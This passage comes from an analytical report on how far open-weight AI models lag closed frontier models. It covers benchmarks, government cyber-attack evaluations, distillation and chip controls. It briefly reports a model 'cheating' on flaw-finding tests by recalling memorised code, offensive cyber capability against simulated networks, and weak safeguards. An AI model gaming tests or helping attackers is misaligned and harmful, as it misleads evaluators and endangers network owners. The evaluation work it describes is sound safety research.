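| Stage | Open-weight median, old score | Closed median, old score | Open-weight median, new score | Closed median, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running and testing searches | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
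| Detection query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

These medians are a poor measure of how far the best open-weight models lag, because the 19 open-weight models include several small ones. The best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on every new measure. But the closed group didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which had led the Intelligence Index since early September. So the results show that the best open-weight models matched strong closed ones on this work, but not that they had reached the frontier.

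### Why private tests show a longer lag

The most common explanation is that open-weight developers train to the test. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that they fail to filter all the benchmark questions out of their training data, tune their models to raise benchmark scores, or both. Tuning can raise scores even if no questions have leaked. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an unusually well-documented open release whose developers chose the mix of training data by the benchmark scores they expected it to produce. This is sensible if the benchmarks reflect what users need, but it also means that the finished model may look better on those benchmarks than on other work.

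Closed developers can do the same, so the explanation only works if open-weight developers do it more. The LessWrong study gives some reasons they might. Large closed developers have more varied data and more business customers who tell them what fails in practice, and benchmark scores probably matter less to them. The study also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the lag on real work is longer than even the private tests show.

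Narrower training would produce a similar result. Coding is a good subject for a developer with limited resources, because a computer can check the answers. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* shows the lag in coding falling from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests grows moderately and the average stays just under five months. The largest K2-Horizon model is similarly uneven. It beats the closed GPT-5.6 Terra on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, but its main weakness is expert-level science, on both a public test and CritPt.

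Narrow training explains this evidence better than leaked questions do. If leaks were the main cause, the gaps should be largest on private tests, whatever the subject. But Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the coding test DeepSWE and is far behind on Terminal-Bench Science, which is public. The two causes could both contribute, and the public-private study can't separate them.

Part of the lag may come from the way testers run open-weight models. To keep private questions from leaking, testers often use outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A faulty set-up at one of these companies can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. The LessWrong post suggests this could lengthen the lag on private tests in particular.

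Settings can have large effects too. Garg and colleagues found that Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 0.39 by default and 0.52 when set to reason at length. They also found that CTI-REALM's limit of 70 messages per task lowered some models' scores, because a model that ran out of messages received zero even for stages it had completed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. Without the limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62, an increase larger than the gap between first and tenth place in the final ranking.

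The choice of judge is another possible source of bias. Artificial Analysis uses three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to grade the work on AA-Briefcase. Using three limits any preference for a model's own family, but none comes from an open-weight family like Kimi or GLM. Garg and colleagues used three open-weight judges, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which was also the top scorer. Removing it from the panel left its score unchanged to two decimal places, and most of the points in CTI-REALM don't depend on a judge.

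A better experiment would compare public and private questions from the same benchmark, using the same host and settings. AutomationBench would suit this because Artificial Analysis already uses a private part of it. Training on leaked questions would raise a model's score only on the public part, while narrow training or a faulty host would lower its scores on both.

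## Official and independent tests of dangerous capabilities

Testers have measured the lag more closely for cybersecurity than for any other dangerous capability. They estimate that open-weight models released in 2026 trail the frontier by about four months to almost nine. The lag tends to be shorter on tests of a single skill and longer on tests that require a model to work its way through a whole computer network. None of these tests measures the lag in biology or chemistry.

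### The British study of July 2026

AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 study. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years of security experience. Every model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

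Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although the top level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the closed models closest to each open model were the same.

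The second kind of test was a simulated network called The Last Ones, which imitates a company with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, longer than the four to seven months that AISI reports overall.

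AISI puts less weight on the networks than on the short tasks because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It used the 70-task subset in 2026 to compare the results with older ones, which makes the apparent narrowing more credible. The best open-weight models of early 2025 were only about a month behind on the ECI, so their general scores would have been a poor guide to their cyber lag.

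The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run, so giving each model the same number of attempts understates what a user on a fixed budget could do with the cheaper model. However, extra runs would not help with a step that the model can never complete.

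### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but uses a different method. It combines several cyber benchmarks using item response theory, the method behind the ECI. CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers, so a faulty outside host can't explain the lag it measured. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check its set-up.

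Across all subjects, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than it was overall.

### What 32 per cent against 76 means

Two weeks later the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in which the score gap was much larger. On the ExploitBench benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

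ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of up to 16 stages it reaches, and its score is the share of all available credit it earns. Kimi K3 earned 32 per cent of the credit, but according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never reached the highest stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

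The table also includes scores that Z.ai reported in August for GLM-5.3 and two closed rivals, taken from Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Nobody had independently verified the scores at the time.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, 8 July | Joint assessment, 23 July | Z.ai, 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 24.4 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32.2 | – |
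| GLM-5.3 | Open | – | – | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | – | – |
| Leading US models (average) | Closed | – | 76.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | – | – | 76.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | – | – | 78.0 |

The joint assessment gives no lag in months, but its scores allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April, scored above Kimi K3's 32 per cent, so closed models had passed its level about three months before Moonshot AI announced it in mid-July. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with a closed model from February. The lag was therefore probably between three and five and a half months, consistent with the ECI figure of just over four months. The 44-point gap mainly shows how far closed models had advanced since the spring. AISI counts the April releases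 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

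The assessment was preliminary. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have these filters, so someone with an ordinary account might score much lower than 76 per cent with a leading closed model. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For ordinary users, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

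### Epoch AI's cyber index

In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on its Cyber ECI, a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a flaw into an attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

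*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, reports a longer lag than the four months AISI found for GLM-5.2. The two figures have different end dates, so the longer lag may not mean that open-weight models were falling further behind. AISI counts to the open-weight model's release, while Epoch AI's figure fits the dates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only if it runs to October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two more weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting from the first closed model with a higher score to the end of August gives a lag of four to five months.

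Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 point to a similar lag. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and that Claude Mythos Preview, from April, did so in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used the results to argue that the release was dangerous, so it had a reason to present GLM-5.3 as highly capable. But Z.ai itself reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, which is also close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

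The security-testing company Irregular found a longer lag. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that require a multi-stage attack, and the model completed three at least once. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That is eight to nine months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

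### Single skills and long attacks

Every lag in the table below ends at the open-weight model's release. The table includes a result from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which applies METR's time-horizon measure to cybersecurity tasks.

| Tester | Type of test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
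| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | Combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| *Time Horizons* | Length of task | GLM-5 | – | 5.7 months |
| AISI | 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
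| AISI | 32-step network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Irregular | Multi-stage scenarios | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | 8 to 9 months |

All the lags above six months come from tests that chain many steps together. Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack, as they do under GDP.pdf's strict scoring. If the steps were independent and allowed only one try each, a model that succeeds on 98 per cent of steps would complete all 32 about half the time, and one that succeeds on 95 per cent would do so about one time in five. Real models can retry, which reduces the effect, but an open-weight model could still match a recent closed model on single tasks and only a much older one in a long attack on a network.

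A November 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals fits this pattern. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted-access OpenAI model, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives on two simulated networks, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. The difference was larger on the harder network, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives there and DeepSeek's met 21, as Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports, citing WIRED.

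### When general scores mislead

An open-weight model can look close to the frontier on general tests because many of these tests are now too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trails Claude Mythos Preview by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by less than a point on a mathematics contest. The gap is 36 points on ExploitBench and 38 points on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The large gap on ExploitBench is therefore partly due to the test's difficulty, and only partly to its subject.

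The measured lag also depends on the choice of cyber test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, the same two models were almost 24 points apart. An index of tests like CyberGym would show hardly any lag, but the Cyber ECI consists mostly of tests like ExploitBench.

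Developers' priorities can also make a model's lag in cybersecurity differ from its general lag. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, yet CAISI found it only a modest improvement on the older DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI trained without cybersecurity data, may likewise have a much larger lag in cybersecurity than the general lag Raschka measured. The cybersecurity lag can also be smaller than the general one, as it is for GLM-5.2.

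### Missing defenders and limited effort

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. These conditions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. Their effect on the open-weight lag is harder to predict, because the test doesn't measure how well models avoid detection, and open-weight models might be closer to the frontier or further behind it in that skill.

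AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even this network had no one responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All three models are OpenAI's, so these results can't yet be used to measure how far open-weight models lag. In December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless cited AISI's work for a general estimate of four to six months.

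Scores also depend on how much effort testers put in. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Larger token budgets can also raise scores considerably. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. If open-weight models gain as much from extra effort as closed ones, the lag will stay about the same. Even so, a user who puts more work into an open-weight model than the testers did could reach a given capability sooner than the lag implies.

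Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so such recall casts doubt on what these tests measure without clearly favouring open or closed models.

### Biology and chemistry

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, but does not measure its knowledge of biology.

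General science tests are no substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology and chemistry, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. The margin of error is about two points for each model, so the scores don't show which is better. Multiple-choice results are also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

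According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind in both cybersecurity and biology but gave no exact figure. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. As with coding, a computer can check the results of a simulated attack, so developers can train the skill cheaply. Work with pathogens or toxic chemicals depends partly on laboratory experience, which is much harder to test this way. Open-weight models could therefore catch up in cybersecurity without making the same progress in biology or chemistry.

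## What sets the size of the lag: compute, copying and the decision to publish

Most open-weight developers have far less compute than the leading closed ones, yet their best models usually trail by only a few months. They make up part of the difference by using their compute efficiently and by learning from the leaders' ideas and models. But a model that nearly matches the frontier shortens the lag only if its developer publishes the weights.

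### A tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. A company with less compute has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. In the essay, Anson Ho asks whether greater efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortfall.

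A constant ratio of compute can produce a constant lag. Suppose that a model's level depends on *effective compute*, meaning processing power multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If leaders and followers both multiply theirs by r each year, and the leaders have G times as much, then

lag in years = log G / log r

If r = 10, a value chosen only for simplicity, a tenfold gap gives a lag of 12 months, a threefold gap just under six months and a twofold gap just under four. The lag stays constant as long as the gap remains the same multiple. If the followers' effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the lag would lengthen by 3.6 months a year.

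This could explain why the lag has not grown much despite the leaders' huge budgets. Lambert (2026), who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, put the lag at a steady six months or so in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He says many experts would have expected it to widen. One reason he suggests is that each further step in performance requires multiplying compute, so even a large advantage gives a modest lead. Ho tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has changed little, though the gap in compute used to train individual models has grown. He adds that even at a constant compute ratio, leaders could still pull away if their own models speed up their research.

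The tenfold figure may overstate Chinese developers' disadvantage in research, because it covers all spending on compute, including the cost of serving customers, and they have fewer customers to serve. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect makes this point in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 conversation with Lambert. Lambert suspects that Chinese developers also get more out of each dollar, perhaps because salaries or computing cost less in China. An engineer who works on Kimi told him that it helps to be catching up rather than advancing the frontier.

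### Innovating with less

A shortage of compute gives researchers a strong reason to save it. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs when reading long texts. It also developed a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Ho adds that followers may be more willing to try unusual designs, because a failed training run costs a leader many times more.

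He nevertheless doubts that followers innovate faster overall. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some ideas, such as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

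Many of the field's most important advances, including reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. This suggests that compute helps labs innovate, but hiring the best researchers could also explain it. Ho concludes that innovation probably favours the leaders, so innovation can't explain how followers keep up.

### Copying ideas

Copying takes fewer resources than inventing. Ideas spread when researchers publish, change jobs or talk to friends, and rivals may try something just because they hear it is possible.

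Ho's clearest example involves AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team working from a few general details of the design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 per cent on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Ho estimates that it used about half the compute.

Reasoning models also spread quickly, with several developers following OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher. Reasoning improved efficiency much more than most new ideas do, so developers that copied it early could catch up quickly. This may be why the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025.

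In more ordinary times, Ho doesn't expect copying to make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new idea on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and they wouldn't need so many experiments if they could copy finished recipes.

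Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. Lambert sees one possible advantage for the Chinese companies, which deliberately build on one another's published ideas, while researchers in Silicon Valley share secrets informally. Using one another's published work could save each Chinese company some experiments, but American companies can read the same papers.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

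Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, favours followers more clearly, because only they have a stronger rival to learn from. DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 answers from its own R1, roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives each model's size in active parameters, the ones it uses to produce each token.

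| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (contest mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

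The largest distilled model scores within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest scores 84 per cent on MATH but only 34 per cent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25. A distilled model can therefore score almost as well as its teacher on one test and much worse on another.

The savings in compute vary just as widely. Ho finds that distillation reduced the compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. For broader abilities he relies on two rougher comparisons, one of training data and one of model size, which don't translate directly into compute. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer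 parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

Ho estimates that distillation makes followers several times more efficient, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. A threefold to fivefold saving, for instance, would leave a gap of two to about three times. In the simple formula above, with r = 10, that would cut the lag from a year to about four to six months. This is close to many of the measured lags, but both inputs are rough guesses, so the match only weakly supports the explanation.

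Reinforcement learning may be making distillation less useful. Lambert explains that answers from Claude or GPT give a model good examples to imitate at the start, but the model then has to practise on its own, making tens of millions of attempts in a large training run. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that distillation now matters more, because followers can use the strongest closed models to grade these attempts. Lambert replies that grading millions of them this way would be extremely slow and expensive. His objection is convincing for a whole training run, though a follower could still pay to have a small sample graded.

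Lambert also points out that the strongest model isn't always the best one to distill from. One of the best open collections of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, which is now an old model. And if distillation were enough on its own, any developer could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their answers, but few have. He thinks distillation moves a trailing developer forward by a few months in a particular subject.

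### What the accusations establish

DeepSeek's experiment shows that distillation works. Most claims about how much Chinese companies have distilled from American models come from the American companies themselves.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It attributed at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax. Ho estimates that these amount to about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. In June Anthropic told a US Senate committee that roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Business Standard reports that Alibaba denied this.

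By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and traced part of it to people associated with Moonshot AI, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

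Outsiders can't check the account records behind these numbers, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It describes the campaigns as suspected, and even an accurate count of exchanges wouldn't measure how much they improved a model. Some independent evidence suggests that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

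The effect of defences against distillation is a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic described stronger measures in October, and according to Tom's Hardware, hiding a model's reasoning has made copying harder. Followers want the reasoning most because it teaches a model how to reach an answer. Reuters' sources say the defences slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which should not have happened if distillation had contributed little. They also say Moonshot AI has turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are anonymous, and people working on a late project may prefer to blame something outside it, but their accounts are the most direct evidence so far that distillation was shortening the lag.

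### The limits on rented chips

Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to ship chips such as Nvidia's H100 to China. Chinese developers could get around this by renting the same chips in other countries. Lambert said in July 2026 that these rentals had grown massively over the previous six to nine months.

The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, instead accuses Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation and of using banned chips. Moonshot AI credits its own design. Rented chips, distillation and better design could all have contributed, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

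In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting compute from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that are linked to work as one count together towards that amount.

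The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Running at 30 per cent of their top speed of roughly 10^15 calculations per second, these would need about seven months to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, and almost six years to train one that took ten times as much compute. The rule therefore allows enough compute for experiments and smaller models, but not for a flagship model. A developer could rent smaller amounts of compute at several unconnected sites, but would struggle to combine them for a single large training run.

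The rule took effect on 19 November. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case. The rule may face legal challenges. BIS previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

Companies reacted before that deadline. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot AI reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg found data centres in the region now had spare capacity.

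### Late flagships

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of Reuters' sources says that defences against distillation partly caused the delay, and that Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Tom's Hardware blames the delay on reduced access to chips. The dates fit Reuters' account better, because the rule took effect only in the month the model was due, and existing operators still had 90 days to apply for a licence. But Nvidia had told data centres earlier in November that non-Chinese companies must make up 51 per cent of their business, so tighter supply may have contributed.

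Tom's Hardware reported that limit in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, but said it was unclear how well it worked.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows the updates between flagships, which refine an existing model. He said losing rented chips disrupts pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. Z.ai's experience only partly fits his account. On 23 November it released an update, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the defences against distillation reportedly delayed its flagship.

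Moonshot AI is more exposed to the chip rule because it rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if the company lost all access to compute abroad. The person said capacity within China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

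A longer interval between releases raises the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose one developer makes all the best open-weight models, and each arrives four months behind the frontier. If the developer releases a model every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten just before the next release, and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. Rival releases and smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce this effect.

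Chinese chips could eventually replace some of the rented ones. Brand thinks the Chinese company Meituan very likely trained a recent LongCat model entirely on domestic chips, as it claims. But Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. Z.ai and DeepSeek have already worked with Huawei on its Ascend chips, so they may cope better than Moonshot AI.

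### When a developer keeps the weights

Compute and copying determine how good a follower's model is, but the lag of open-weight models also depends on whether the follower publishes the model's weights. If Moonshot AI had sold Kimi K3 only through its own service, the company would have been just as close to the frontier, but the open-weight lag on the ECI would have kept growing from almost eight months instead of falling to a little over four.

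Meta has changed course on open weights more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It later returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, but only partially, because a closed version came first.

Ho notes that since mid-2024 Alibaba has mostly published its smaller models and kept its best ones closed. In July 2026 it promised to publish its next large model. It did release the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max, but under a licence that restricts commercial use. A 27-billion-parameter version came with the permissive Apache licence. The Japanese technology site @IT describes these terms in its summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

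A restrictive licence lengthens the lag only for users who comply with it. A law-abiding company may have to wait for another model or negotiate with Alibaba, while a criminal can use the weights on the day they appear.

Developers also often wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July, 11 days later. The wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 days. RedMonk finds that 10 to 14 days is typical for Chinese models, while American ones often take over 100. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI is 133 days if counted to the announcement and 144 if counted to the scheduled release of the weights.

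Very large models can take even longer to become useful. Lambert thought it might be another month before people could adapt Kimi K3 to their own work at scale. Brand was more optimistic about simply running it, because developers now give hosting companies the weights in advance.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Publishing makes most sense for companies that earn their money elsewhere. Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, IBM's support its consulting and software businesses, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their cloud services. Google and Meta can also fund model development from advertising profits.

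Companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have no such business to rely on. Once they release a model's weights, other companies can host it and compete for the same customers. A short delay lets the developer be the only seller for a while, and a licence can require large hosts to pay. RedMonk finds that delays are getting longer overall and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones. It also suggests that some developers may have closed their models because they lacked a clear way to make money.

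Competition can also push companies to publish their models. Baidu had been committed to closed models but published ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1, citing DeepSeek as a reason. A company with a weaker model loses little by publishing it, since customers can already download a better one. The incentive to stay closed is strongest for a follower whose model is good enough to compete with the leaders for customers, and publishing that model would shorten the lag most.

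Chinese developers have some support that could offset this. A state fund of about $8 billion and other programmes back Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to openness in AI. Alibaba still kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

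## Extending the trend line, and how such forecasts fared

Three analyses published between June and August 2026 forecast the lag by extending the trend in past lags. Their forecasts ranged from the gap closing by December to it never closing. In December, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind the frontier.

### Zero on 3 December

The December date came from Doubleword, an AI company. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) found that the lag on the Intelligence Index began to shrink around the summer of 2024. Dborin drew a straight line through the data in June 2026, and the line reached zero on 3 December.

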